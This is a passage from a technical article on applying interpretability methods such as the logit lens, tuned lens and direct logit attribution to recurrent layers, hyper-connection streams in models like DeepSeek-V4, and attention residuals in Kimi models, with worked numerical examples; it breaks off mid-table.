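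The layer computes a_t, b_t and c_t from the current input. The values in a_t lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the old memory the layer keeps. The memory update has the same form as the carry-map rule, with tokens in place of layers.

Mamba overwrites its memory across time, but that memory stays inside the layer. As Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, each layer multiplies y_t by a gate, projects the result back to the width of the hidden state and adds it to the residual stream.

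How a model combines its layers is independent of how it updates its memory over time. In *mHC-SSM*, Mutlu, Doğan and Tuncer (2026) built a small recurrent language model with plain addition between layers, then placed the same kind of recurrent block among several mixed hidden vectors. The first version meets the conditions for direct logit attribution as well as any pre-norm transformer. Attribution in the second must also account for the mixing matrices, although the memory update rule is the same.

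Many current recurrent layers use the delta rule, which can replace an old entry as well as letting the whole memory fade. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use a version called Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses attention. According to LMSYS, Qwen models have combined Gated DeltaNet with attention from version 3.5 through 3.8. For each head, the memory is a matrix S:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

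y_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The layer stores the value v_t under the key k_t and retrieves a value with the query q_t. The number α_t makes everything in memory fade. With α_t = 0.99, an otherwise undisturbed entry keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. The factor in brackets is the same erasing matrix as in *Deep Delta Learning*, which borrowed it from these models and applies it from layer to layer. If β_t is 1 and a new key equals an old one, the new value completely replaces the old one.

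Hybrids of this kind can outperform full attention as well as use less computation. The Qwen team compared three 28-layer models with 25 billion parameters each. The hybrid averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, while the model with attention in every layer averaged 49.9%.

### Lenses on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues argued in 2024 that the tuned lens should work on recurrent models because it requires only pre-norm residual blocks. They trained tuned lenses on three Mamba models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and on a 3-billion-parameter version of RWKV, another recurrent design. At every layer, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers.

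The logit lens had similar perplexity on Mamba and RWKV in later layers, but much higher perplexity on Mamba in early ones. Paulo and colleagues trace this to Mamba's tied embeddings, which make early states decode to the input token. The same happens in the transformers BLOOM and OPT-125M, so recurrence isn't the cause. In the smallest Mamba, with 130 million parameters, even the tuned lens mostly showed input tokens in the early layers.

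Ensign and Garriga-Alonso relied on addition across depth to study one task in a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office, and Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone. The model has to answer "Lucas", and it was right on about 96% of such prompts.

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the researchers could replace what layer i contributes to the input of a later layer j without changing anything else:

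new input_j = input_j − output_i + output_i from another prompt

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also removed layers by setting their writes to zero. Removing layer 0 or layer 39 ruined the answers, but they could do without about half of the layers when they removed the least harmful one at each step. They consider these results compatible with either one basis shared by the whole network or separate bases before and after layer 39.

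They then blocked each layer's ability to move task information between tokens and restored it one layer at a time, until the model answered about 90% of the prompts correctly. They always had to restore layers 15 and 39, but needed layer 0 in only 18% of cases. Layer 0 therefore seems to matter mostly for processing each token in place.

These results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters and no attention layers, so they are only indirect evidence about large hybrids. Barez and colleagues list the transfer of interpretability methods beyond transformers as an open problem.

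Some models are recurrent over depth instead of time. Huginn passes its hidden state through the same block of layers repeatedly, then through two final layers called the coda. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decodes Huginn's intermediate states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs the two final layers before the unembedding. The coda lens is similar to the extended logit lens for GPT-Neo, but Huginn's coda normally turns the output of a repeated block into a prediction. It may therefore be better suited to intermediate states than an ordinary transformer's last layer is to states from the middle layers.

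### What a lens on the hidden state misses

A recurrent layer keeps its memory separate from the hidden state, which receives only what the layer retrieves for the current token. The memory usually differs in size from the hidden state, and no matrix in the network maps it directly to the vocabulary.

Suppose a delta-rule memory stores the value (0, 2) under the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 0) under the key (0, 1). If the current query is (1, 0), the layer retrieves (0, 2), which favours B. The value (3, 0), which favours A, stays in memory, and no lens on this token's hidden state can show it. If the next token's query is (0, 1), the layer retrieves (3, 0), and A suddenly gains support in the lens readings even though nothing new has entered the memory.

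Transformers have a milder version of this problem. In the test with the word "plasma", GPT-2 kept the word at an earlier position until a late layer copied it. But attention computes its keys and values directly from the earlier position's hidden states, so decoding those states tells us something about what a later token can retrieve. In a purely recurrent model, later tokens have no access to the earlier hidden states, so a lens might show "Lucas" clearly at the position of the name even though the memory has since overwritten it.

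Similarly, direct logit attribution gives a recurrent layer's total contribution to the next token's logit exactly, apart from the frozen scale, but doesn't show which earlier tokens supplied it.

### Reading the memory itself

One can trace a recurrent layer's output back to earlier tokens by freezing its coefficients. Writing M_t for the whole factor α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) and unrolling the update over tokens, starting from an empty memory, gives

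y_t = Σ_(i≤t) w_(t,i) v_i, where w_(t,i) = β_i q_tᵀ M_t M_(t−1) ⋯ M_(i+1) k_i

Each weight w_(t,i) measures how much of the value from token i the layer retrieves at token t. These weights work like attention weights, except that they can be negative and needn't add up to one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso mention earlier work that extracted such hidden attention matrices from Mamba.

Qwen's layers normalise y_t and multiply it by an output gate before projecting it to the hidden state, so continuing to the logits also requires holding the normalisation divisor and the gate fixed. The layer's contribution to a logit then splits into one part for each earlier token. As with attention, this split doesn't explain why the layer retrieved those tokens. It also leaves out the effect of any token that acted by erasing another token's entry.

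A small weight can mean that the memory has lost the entry or that the current query doesn't match it. The length of M_t ⋯ M_(i+1) k_i can distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on the query. It starts at 1 when the layer stores the entry and approaches 0 as later tokens erase it. One could also choose a query, compute what the memory would return, and decode the result with the layer's output matrix and the unembedding. But the result would depend on the chosen query, and the method would require the logit lens's assumption that the layer writes in the final basis.

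Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a simpler measure of retention. For layer 39, they computed the cosine similarity between what each token adds to the memory and the memory's state at later tokens. The entries that lasted came from the token immediately after each name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso warn against relying on this measure too heavily, since it isn't causal.

The one-token shift also shows how token-level attribution can mislead. Before a Mamba layer updates its memory, it mixes each input with those of the three previous tokens. Experiments that altered each part of this mixing step separately gave evidence that layer 39 uses it to move names one position forward. An attribution based only on the memory would therefore credit the "and" or the comma after a name instead of the name. Gated DeltaNet has a similar mixing step, so attribution would need to trace its values back through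 that step too.

Changing the memory's inputs gave stronger evidence about its contents. For each name, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the inputs to layer 39's memory, then used these averages to replace one name with another. The model's answer changed accordingly, which suggests that the memory represents names linearly. The first and second mentions of a name needed different vectors, so a single fixed direction for "Lucas" would not detect both.

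Paulo and colleagues changed the memory directly. They took the difference between the memory states produced by two instructions, one to use French and one to write in English, and added half of it to the memory of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model just before its reply. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. They also steered Mamba and RWKV by adding vectors to the memory, to the residual stream, or to both. Steering both worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, possibly because a change to the residual stream also alters what later layers store.

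In a hybrid model, even a complete readout of the recurrent memories wouldn't show everything the model can still retrieve. The attention layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keep their own keys and values for earlier tokens, so a name that every Gated DeltaNet layer has erased may still reach the prediction through an attention layer.

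## Hyper-connections: several hidden vectors mixed at every layer

Hyper-connections replace a transformer's single hidden vector with several, called streams, and mix them with a small learned matrix at every sublayer. DeepSeek-V4 uses four streams for each token and, unlike the Gated Residual, moves content between them. Mixing can carry a layer's output into streams the layer didn't write to, so direct logit attribution has to track that output across streams. The logit lens has to combine the streams into one reading.

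### The update and its three maps

Zhu and colleagues introduced hyper-connections (HC) in 2024 to widen the residual stream without widening the layers themselves. Suppose the rows of a matrix X_l hold the n streams of one token. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update for one sublayer as

X_(l+1) = H_res X_l + H_postᵀ F_l(H_pre X_l)

H_pre is a row of n read weights that combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width, which is the input to the attention or MLP sublayer F_l. H_post is a row of n write weights that set how much of the sublayer's output goes to each stream. H_res is an n × n matrix that carries the old streams forward, and its row i gives the share of each old stream in new stream i. With one stream and all three maps equal to 1, the update is plain addition.

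The network computes the three maps for every token and every sublayer from the current streams and learned constants. Attention and the MLPs still run at their usual width, so the design adds little arithmetic. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites an experiment from the original HC paper in which hyper-connections raised a 7-billion-parameter model's computation from 13.36 to 13.38 billion operations per token. Storing and moving the wider state adds more overhead. DeepSeek's optimised implementation with four streams increases training time by 6.7%.

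### Why the mixing matrix needed a constraint

Over many sublayers, the carried state is multiplied by a long product of mixing matrices, which the original design does not limit. Xie and colleagues measured the amplification in a 27-billion-parameter HC model by taking the largest row or column sum of the product, in absolute value. Plain addition would give 1, but the HC model peaked at about 3,000. Its training loss also jumped unexpectedly around step 12,000, when its gradients became unstable.

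Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) address this by making H_res doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, and no such matrix can increase the state's norm, so the product stays bounded at any depth. The design also keeps the read and write weights non-negative to prevent streams from cancelling each other.

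To get such a matrix for four streams, the network computes 16 unrestricted numbers and applies the exponential function to make them positive. It then divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats this 20 times. The rows are rescaled last, so their sums are 1 up to rounding, but this slightly changes the column sums, which are only approximately 1.

In the 27-billion-parameter experiments, mHC ended with a training loss 0.021 lower than plain addition and scored higher on all eight benchmarks. The largest amplification fell from about 3,000 to about 1.6.

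### DeepSeek-V4 and other variants

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models that use mHC with four streams and 20 normalisation rounds. V4-Flash has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, and it mixes its streams 86 times, once in each sublayer. V4-Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters. According to Raschka, the later V4.1-Flash keeps the four streams, but each sublayer uses read weights that the previous sublayer computed, which saves a pass through the wide state.

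Other designs change the mixing matrix. The simplest one sets H_res to the identity, which removes mixing and leaves only the read and write weights. Tencent's Hy4-preview does this, as Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*. Their design, SimpleHC, also removes mixing and computes the weights for four consecutive sublayers from the same state.

A third variant, mHC-lite, builds H_res as a weighted average of the 24 ways to reorder four streams, which makes it doubly stochastic by construction. *cmHC* (2026) modifies mHC-lite to require a minimum amount of mixing in some layers. *oHC* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead makes H_res a rotation, which preserves the state's length.

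### Mixing leaves the direction of a write intact

For attribution, we again freeze every input-dependent weight at its value on one input. Let f_l be the vector that sublayer l outputs, p_l its row of write weights and H_l its mixing matrix. Unrolling the update gives

X_L = H_(L−1) ⋯ H_0 X_0 + Σ_l H_(L−1) ⋯ H_(l+1) p_lᵀ f_l

In each term of the sum, everything in front of f_l multiplies out to a column of n numbers, one per stream. Every stream therefore contains f_l multiplied by some number. Before the unembedding, the model has to pool the final streams into one vector. If it does so with a row of weights q, the pooled vector is

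q X_L = a_emb h_0 + Σ_l a_l f_l, where a_l = q H_(L−1) ⋯ H_(l+1) p_lᵀ

Each a_l is a single number, so a write reaches the unembedding in its original direction, scaled by a_l. Rotations, coordinate-wise gates and erasures can change that direction because they act on the coordinates within a vector. H_res acts on whole streams, so the first coordinate of one stream mixes only with the first coordinates of the others.

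Direct logit attribution therefore works as before, except that each write is multiplied by its a_l. All heads in a sublayer share the same a_l, so splitting the write among them needs no further frozen values. For the embedding, a_emb is the sum of the pooling weights, because every stream starts as a copy of the embedding and averaging identical copies doesn't change them.

In mHC, every factor in a_l is non-negative if the pooling weights are non-negative, so a write that favours A over B when a layer produces it can never favour B at the end. The original HC allows negative weights, and rotation matrices usually have negative entries, so in those designs a_l can be negative and reverse a write's effect.

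The same calculation shows how much of an earlier sublayer's write a later sublayer receives, if we replace q with the later sublayer's read weights and stop the product there. This amount is always 1 in a plain transformer. With hyper-connections, it can be close to 0 if the later sublayer mostly reads streams that the earlier one hardly wrote to. With identity mixing, it is the dot product of the earlier sublayer's write weights and the later one's read weights.

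Zhang and colleagues tested how much these connections matter by removing them within groups of four sublayers. The sublayers' outputs still entered the streams at the end of each group. Loss rose from 1.660 to 1.705, which is worse than the 1.678 of a model with one ordinary residual stream.

### The sum of the streams

If we pool by simply adding the streams, the mixing matrices drop out. Let s_l be the sum of all streams before sublayer l. Mixing multiplies each old stream's contribution to the sum by the corresponding column sum of H_res. If all the column sums are 1, then

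s_(l+1) = s_l + (p_(l,1) + … + p_(l,n)) f_l

The sum of the streams is then an ordinary residual stream in which each write is scaled by the sum of its write weights. Guo and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the average of the streams, which a doubly stochastic matrix leaves unchanged.

In the two-layer example, suppose two streams both start as the embedding (1, 0), and H_res has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) in both layers. The layers output the same vectors as before, (0, 2) and (1, −0.5). Layer 1's write weights are 1 and 0.25, and layer 2's are 0.5 and 1.

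| Step | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Sum | A's lead in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | +2 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) | (2, 2.5) | −0.5 |
| After layer 2 mixes the streams | (1, 1.7) | (1, 0.8) | (2, 2.5) | −0.5 |
| After layer 2 adds its write | (1.5, 1.45) | (2, 0.3) | (3.5, 1.75) | +1.75 |

Mixing changes both streams but not their sum. Layer 1's write counts 1.25 times and layer 2's counts 1.5 times, so A's final lead splits into

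1.75 = 2 (embedding) − 2.5 (layer 1) + 2.25 (layer 2)

After layer 1, the logit lens gives B for the first stream and A for the second. Each answer accurately describes its stream, but neither is the network's provisional prediction, which depends on how the model combines the streams.

The sum records every write exactly, but it doesn't fully describe the state. A sublayer reads H_pre X_l, so two states with the same sum can lead to different writes.

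### How DeepSeek-V4 pools its streams

After DeepSeek-V4's last layer, Raschka explains, a separate learned component combines the four streams into one vector, rather than simply adding them. This vector then goes through the final normalisation and the unembedding. MindStudio's *DeepSeek V4 adaptation design*, a technical document about running the model, lists this component's steps as a normalisation, a linear map, a sigmoid and a weighted sum. The weights in this sum are therefore positive and depend on the input. V4.1-Flash combines its streams using the read weights that its last sublayer computed.

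The first result still applies if we also freeze the pooling weights. The second describes V4's readout only when the four weights are equal, though their shared value needn't be 1 because the final normalisation removes any common factor.

In the example, suppose the model pools with weights of 1 and 0.5. The pooled vector is (2.5, 1.6), and A's lead is

0.9 = 1.5 (embedding) − 2.1 (layer 1) + 1.5 (layer 2)

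The attribution now has to account for mixing, because layer 2 changes the weights of layer 1's write from 1 and 0.25 to 0.85 and 0.4 when it mixes the streams. The pooled vector therefore contains 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.05 copies of that write. Ignoring the mixing would give 1.125 copies and a total lead of 0.75, which doesn't match the model's output.

The column sums are a second source of error when using the plain sum. After 20 rounds of normalisation, each matrix's column sums are close to 1, but the small deviations compound when the matrices are multiplied over many sublayers. Xie and colleagues found a maximum column sum of about 1.6 for such a product. They measured this in their 27-billion-parameter model, but V4 uses the same procedure and number of rounds. A write that went only into the stream with that column sum would count about 1.6 times in the final sum instead of once. Since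 every row still sums to 1, the four column sums add up to 4, so the other three would average about 0.8. The embedding keeps its correct weight because all four streams start with a copy of it.

Recording the actual matrices during the run avoids this error. Each has only 16 entries, so multiplying them takes almost no compute. The table shows how the two results apply to the other designs.

| Design | Mixing matrix | Can mixing reverse a write? | Is the sum of the streams an ordinary residual stream? |
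|---|---|---|---|
| HC | unrestricted | yes | no |
| mHC (DeepSeek-V4) | non-negative, exact row sums, approximate column sums | no | approximately |
| mHC-lite, cmHC | exactly doubly stochastic | no | yes, up to rounding |
| Identity mixing (Hy4-preview, SimpleHC) | identity | no | yes, and so is each stream |
| oHC | rotation | yes | not in general |

### Choosing what a lens decodes

The logit lens sets all later writes to zero. Doing the same in the unrolled formula, while keeping the later mixing matrices, leaves

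lens_l = W_U · Norm(q H_(L−1) ⋯ H_l X_l)

The pooling weights and the matrices combine into one weight per stream. With pooling weights of 1 and 0.5, the weights after layer 1 of the example are 0.9 and 0.6. The lens decodes (1.5, 2.1), where B leads by 0.6, which matches the first two terms of the attribution. But as with gates, this reading includes some of the later computation.

One could instead apply the model's own pooling component to the intermediate streams. This requires no later layers, but training fitted that component only to final states. Adding the streams is simpler, but it gives them equal weight even if the model does not. The choice of method matters most when the streams point in different directions.

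A tuned lens could learn the weighting by taking all four streams as input. For V4-Flash, each translator matrix would then have about 67 million entries, compared with 17 million for a single stream of the same width. One can also extend the Jacobian lens to several streams by taking the derivative of the pooled final vector with respect to each stream.

### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its streams

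Zhao and colleagues recorded the maps and streams of V4-Flash on 512 passages of web text. To measure how widely a sublayer spreads its reads or writes, they scaled its weights to sum to 1 and computed

effective streams = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + p_3² + p_4²)

This is 4 if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single stream has all the weight. The average was 2.0 for reads and 1.8 for writes, so a typical sublayer uses about two of the four streams.

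The streams that sublayers read most heavily change with depth. In layers 0 to 21, stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight in 32 of 44 sublayers. In layers 22 to 42, stream 2 or 3 had the largest in 36 of 42. A sublayer's largest write weight was on a different stream from its largest read weight 38% of the time. A lens that decoded the same stream at every depth would therefore miss much of what the layers read.

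The streams also hold different vectors. They start out identical, but from layer 1 onwards their average pairwise cosine similarity was 0.404, ranging from 0.235 to 0.564 across sublayers. Similarity rose towards the output, but even there, reading one stream cannot replace reading the pooled state.

Zhao and colleagues then tested how much the weaker connections matter. Dropping the smallest read or write weight for each token, and rescaling the other three to keep the same total, raised perplexity by 2.4–2.7%. Keeping only the two largest raised it by 12–14%, so the model depends on more than the two streams the effective count suggests. With only two write weights, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, while accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU hardly changed.

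The mixing happens mostly in the first half of the network. On average, each new stream took about 9% of its content from the other streams at each sublayer in layers 0 to 21, and about 2% in layers 22 to 42. These percentages follow from the matrices' average distance from the identity, which Zhao and colleagues report as 0.046 and 0.009. Replacing the later matrices with the identity raised perplexity by only 1.9% and left the average score on six benchmarks almost unchanged. Replacing the early ones raised perplexity by 41%, as mentioned in the section on gates, but fixing them at their average values raised it by only 0.2%.

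Attribution should still include the later matrices. With an exchange of 2% per sublayer, more than half of a stream's original content has been through another stream at some point by the end of 42 sublayers. Removing this exchange has only a small effect on perplexity, but the unmodified model still performs it, and the coefficients a_l depend on it.

### Does constrained mixing do anything?

Xie and colleagues found that the mixing matrix provided most of the benefit of the original HC. It lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding learned read and write weights lowered it by only another 0.005. Zhang and colleagues got a different result once they constrained the matrix. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different parts switched off:

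| Read and write weights | Mixing matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary residual stream | none | 1.678 |
| Learned | doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 |
| Learned | identity | 1.660 |
| Learned | unrestricted | 1.657 |
| Fixed and equal | doubly stochastic | 1.678 |
| Fixed and equal | unrestricted | 1.660 |

Doubly stochastic mixing is barely better than no mixing when the weights are learned, and no better than a single stream when they are fixed and equal. If the streams start as copies and every layer writes equally to all of them, they stay identical, because averaging identical vectors doesn't change them. The model is then an ordinary transformer with redundant copies of its hidden state. An unrestricted matrix can scale the copies differently, so the model can use them even without learned write weights.

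At 30 billion parameters, mHC and identity mixing reached the same loss, 1.561. Identity mixing was more stable when Zhang and colleagues stress-tested a 230-billion-parameter model by training at ten times the normal learning rate. The gradients of the mHC model spiked to about 1.9 million, while those of the identity version stayed bounded.

Guo and colleagues point out a drawback of doubly stochastic mixing, which is that it keeps the average of the streams fixed and can only preserve or shrink the differences between them. In the two-layer example, the streams differ by (0, 1.5) after layer 1, and mixing reduces this to (0, 0.9). Ten such steps would leave only 0.6% of the original difference. In their experiments, the average cosine similarity between streams was 0.81 with mHC and 0.66 with identity mixing.

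Strong mixing would simplify attribution, because it would soon spread early writes evenly over all streams. Every way of pooling the streams would then count those writes in the same proportions. This doesn't seem to happen in V4-Flash, since its streams are much less alike than those in either of Guo and colleagues' models.

It isn't clear why V4-Flash mixes so little in its later layers. Either exchange between the streams is of little use there, or training has trouble moving the matrices away from the identity. Zhao and colleagues point out that we can't tell which from the finished model. *cmHC* offers some evidence for the second explanation. In its experiments, mHC-lite models started with matrices close to various reorderings of the streams, and the average matrix stayed close to its starting point in each case. The final matrices may therefore partly reflect their starting values.

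### Smaller models and the ablate-and-rescue study

Smaller models can use their streams differently. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied HC models with 120 and 360 million parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, reads, writes and interpretable features were concentrated in one dominant stream, and mixing stayed close to the identity. In such a model, decoding the dominant stream would recover most of what a lens could show. Alimaskina and colleagues also found that breaking the symmetry between streams at the start of training can reduce this concentration.

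In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters to test whether streams can substitute for one another. They set two streams to zero at one layer, with all mixing weights frozen at their normal values, and measured the KL divergence between the normal and altered predictions. They then restored one of the two streams and measured how much of the divergence disappeared.

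When streams 0 and 2 were both set to zero, restoring only stream 0 removed 80.6% of the resulting divergence, averaged over layers, and restoring only stream 2 removed 74.8%. Peng and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. The gap was larger for streams 1 and 3, although their representations were fairly similar. Restoring stream 3 removed 82.4%, and restoring stream 1 removed 66.6%.

High percentages are weak evidence that one stream acts as a backup for another. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams contribute the same thing and their contributions add up, removing both changes the logits twice as much as removing one and causes four times the divergence. Restoring either stream then removes 75% of the divergence. If the contributions were equally large but unrelated, restoring either would remove about 50%. Setting whole streams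 to zero isn't a small change, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the results for streams 0 and 2 can be explained without compensation between streams. The difference between streams 1 and 3 is more informative, because it shows that similar representations can matter to different degrees.

Peng and colleagues also replaced one stream at a time with its value from a slightly different prompt. Streams 0 and 2 affected the prediction more than the other two, and only stream 2 kept a strong effect into the middle layers. However, the model is weak. It passed a test of factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, so they had to measure changes in the whole distribution instead of in correct answers.

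### A logit lens test on mHC models

Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. *mHC interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, a LessWrong post, reports trying the logit lens on several streams. The author trained an mHC model and an mHC-lite model, each with four streams and 781 million parameters, and an ordinary transformer for comparison. The author then decoded individual streams and sums of streams.

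The lens worked at earlier layers in the mHC model. The lens's top token reached 90% of its final accuracy by layer 22, compared with layer 31 in the ordinary transformer and layer 35 in the mHC-lite model. All three models ended at about 38% accuracy. The KL divergence from the final prediction fell below 0.5 by layer 24 in the mHC model and by layer 34 in the ordinary transformer.

These figures suggest that a simple way of combining streams can give usable readings, but they don't show that mHC in general makes middle layers easier to decode. There was only one model of each kind, and although both multi-stream models use doubly stochastic mixing, one was easier to decode than the ordinary model and the other was harder.

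On one prompt, individual streams of the mHC-lite model decoded to "sofa", "floor" and "end", while most or all of the mHC model's streams decoded to "floor". The post is inconsistent about which mHC streams agreed. The mHC-lite result resembles the two-layer example, where the streams gave different answers and only the pooled vector determined the output.

The post doesn't test direct logit attribution, but it measures the direct effects of single attention heads by ablation. To see how much error the frozen weights introduce, one could multiply each head's write by its coefficient a_l, project the result onto the unembedding, and compare it with the effect measured by ablation.

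## Attention residuals: every layer reads its own weighted sum

A network with attention residuals (AttnRes) stores each layer's output as a separate vector instead of adding it to a running sum. Each later layer takes its own weighted sum of the stored vectors as input. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, built its largest open model on this design. Direct logit attribution still works if we multiply each write by one extra number. The logit lens is harder to apply because there is no longer a single hidden state to decode.

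### How a layer weights earlier outputs

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, count each attention or MLP sublayer as a layer. Let v_0 be a token's embedding and v_i the output of sublayer i. The input to sublayer l is

x_l = Σ_(i<l) α_(i→l) v_i

with the weights

α_(i→l) = exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ_(j<l) exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_j))

This is the softmax from ordinary attention, applied across depth instead of across the text. Each sublayer uses the same learned query vector w_l for every token, but the weights differ between tokens because the stored vectors do. RMSNorm keeps a vector from getting a high score just because it has a large norm. As Raschka explains in an article also called *Attention Residuals*, the sum only combines vectors from the same token, and the usual attention layers still move information between tokens.

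A pre-norm sublayer can't give more weight to layer 3's output and less to layer 4's, because it receives them already added together. The Kimi Team compare this sum to the memory of a recurrent model and argue that attention can solve the problem across layers, as it did for text.

All queries are zero at the start of training, so each sublayer first receives the plain average of the stored vectors. This average points in the same direction as their sum, and each sublayer normalises its input, so the network initially computes the same output as a pre-norm transformer with the same parameters. The two differ only once the attention weights become unequal, and only the ratios between those weights affect the result.

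The full version must keep every earlier output available. Block AttnRes saves memory by dividing the sublayers into blocks and adding up the outputs within each one. A sublayer then attends over the embedding, the sums of the completed blocks, and the partial sum of its own block. With a single block, this is close to an ordinary transformer, except that the embedding stays separate. The Kimi Team found that about eight blocks recover most of the benefit.

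### Reported gains and released models

The Kimi Team trained models of five sizes, with 194 to 528 million active parameters. Block AttnRes matched the loss they would expect from an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. At the largest size, the loss was 1.719 with plain addition, 1.693 with Block AttnRes, 1.692 with full AttnRes and 1.694 with a form of mHC. AttnRes also had lower loss than plain addition in all 25 combinations of width, depth and number of heads they tested at a fixed compute budget.

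A larger test compared two 48-billion-parameter models that were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and differed only in their residual design. The AttnRes model scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4. On most of the others, the difference was between 0 and 3 points. AttnRes added less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to response time on typical workloads.

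Kimi (2026) announced that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses AttnRes, and its architecture diagram shows the block version. The company says K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, but that gain also reflects changes to attention, the MLPs and the training data. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot released K3's weights in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro in November. The main change to attention in K3.1 Pro is a new type used in 24 of its 93 layers, and Raschka lists no change to the residual design.

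Raschka points out that the released 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear checkpoint uses ordinary addition. It is easy to mistake for an AttnRes model because the large AttnRes test used the same architecture.

Yandex's 80-billion-parameter model also uses the block version. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives a block size of eight sublayers, so each block contains four attention sublayers and four MLPs.

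### Attribution with the output's own weights

The output step has a query of its own and takes a weighted sum in the same way as the sublayers. If a_i is its weight for v_i,

logits = W_U · Norm(Σ_i a_i v_i)

With the weights and the final scale frozen, each write contributes its usual dot product with the unembedding multiplied by a_i. Suppose the layers in the two-layer example write the same vectors as before, and the output's weights are 0.2 for the embedding, 0.3 for layer 1 and 0.5 for layer 2. The final vector is (0.7, 0.35), and A's lead splits into

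0.35 = 0.2 (embedding) − 0.6 (layer 1) + 0.75 (layer 2)

As in mHC, the weights are positive, so a write that favours A can't end up favouring B. But the calculation doesn't require multiplying matrices, because the model computes each a_i directly.

In the block version, all the writes in a completed block share one weight. If both layers of the example were in one block with a weight of 0.6, and the embedding had the remaining 0.4, the contributions would be 0.4, −1.2 and 0.9, giving A a lead of 0.1.

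The weights a_i apply only to the final output. How much of layer 1's write reached layer 2 depends on the weights that layer 2 used, which can be completely different. A write can have almost no weight for the next ten sublayers and then a large weight at the output. With gates or erasure, by contrast, later layers can't recover what an earlier layer has removed from the hidden state.

### What frozen weights hide

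In the full version, removing one write mostly doesn't upset the attribution of the others, even though the weights come from a softmax over all the stored vectors. The score of v_i depends only on v_i and the output's fixed query, so the remaining weights all grow by the same factor. Removing layer 1 from the example raises the other two weights from 0.2 and 0.5 to about 0.29 and 0.71. The final normalisation then removes the common factor. For whole writes, with later layers held fixed, freezing the weights therefore adds no error beyond the one that freezing the final scale already causes.

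The weights matter more when we split a sublayer's write among its attention heads. Suppose, as in the section on direct logit attribution, that layer 1's write (0, 2) is the sum of (1, 0.5) from one head and (−1, 1.5) from another. With a weight of 0.3, the heads contribute 0.15 and −0.75 to A's lead. Removing the second head leaves a write of (1, 0.5), which gets a different score because it points in a different direction. If the write's weight relative to the other writes fell to a third of what it was, the first head's contribution would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. Removing the second head would cause that drop, but the −0.75 attributed to it doesn't include the drop because it was calculated with the weight frozen.

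A head could have no contribution of its own and still affect the prediction by aligning its layer's write more closely with the output's query. Frozen gates have the same limitation.

In Block AttnRes, the problem applies to whole layers as well as heads, because a block's score depends on the sum of its layers' writes. In the example with both layers in one block, that sum is (1, 1.5). Without layer 1 it would be (1, −0.5), so removing layer 1 would also change the weight of layer 2's write. If K3 follows the recommendation of about eight blocks, each block covers roughly a dozen of its 93 layers, and any layer can affect the weight of the others in its block.

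As with gates, the size of the error depends on how much the weights vary between inputs. When the Kimi Team replaced the weights with learned constants in a model with 16 attention and 16 MLP sublayers, the loss rose from 1.737 to 1.749, compared with 1.766 for plain addition. Constant weights therefore achieved more than half of the gain over plain addition, and the rest required weights that depend on the input. DenseFormer, an earlier design that also uses constant weights, gave no gain (1.767), so how a model applies constant weights evidently matters too.

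The Kimi Team also tried computing the query from the current hidden state, which lowered the loss further, to 1.731. They kept the fixed query because the alternative needs an extra matrix for every layer and makes generation slower. The fixed query is also better for attribution, because if the query depended on the input, removing one write could change the ratios between all the other weights.

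### No single state after a layer

The logit lens decodes the hidden state after layer l, but in an AttnRes network that state is a list of separate vectors. Applying the lens requires first combining them into a weighted sum, and the result depends on the weights used in that sum.

Suppose layer 2 of the example reads the embedding with a weight of 0.9 and layer 1's write with a weight of 0.1. Its input is then (0.9, 0.2), which decodes to A. The output's weights for the same two vectors are 0.2 and 0.3. If we rescale them to add up to 1, they become 0.4 and 0.6 and give (0.4, 1.2), which decodes to B.

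| Vector decoded after layer 1 | Value | Leading token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 2) | B by 1 |
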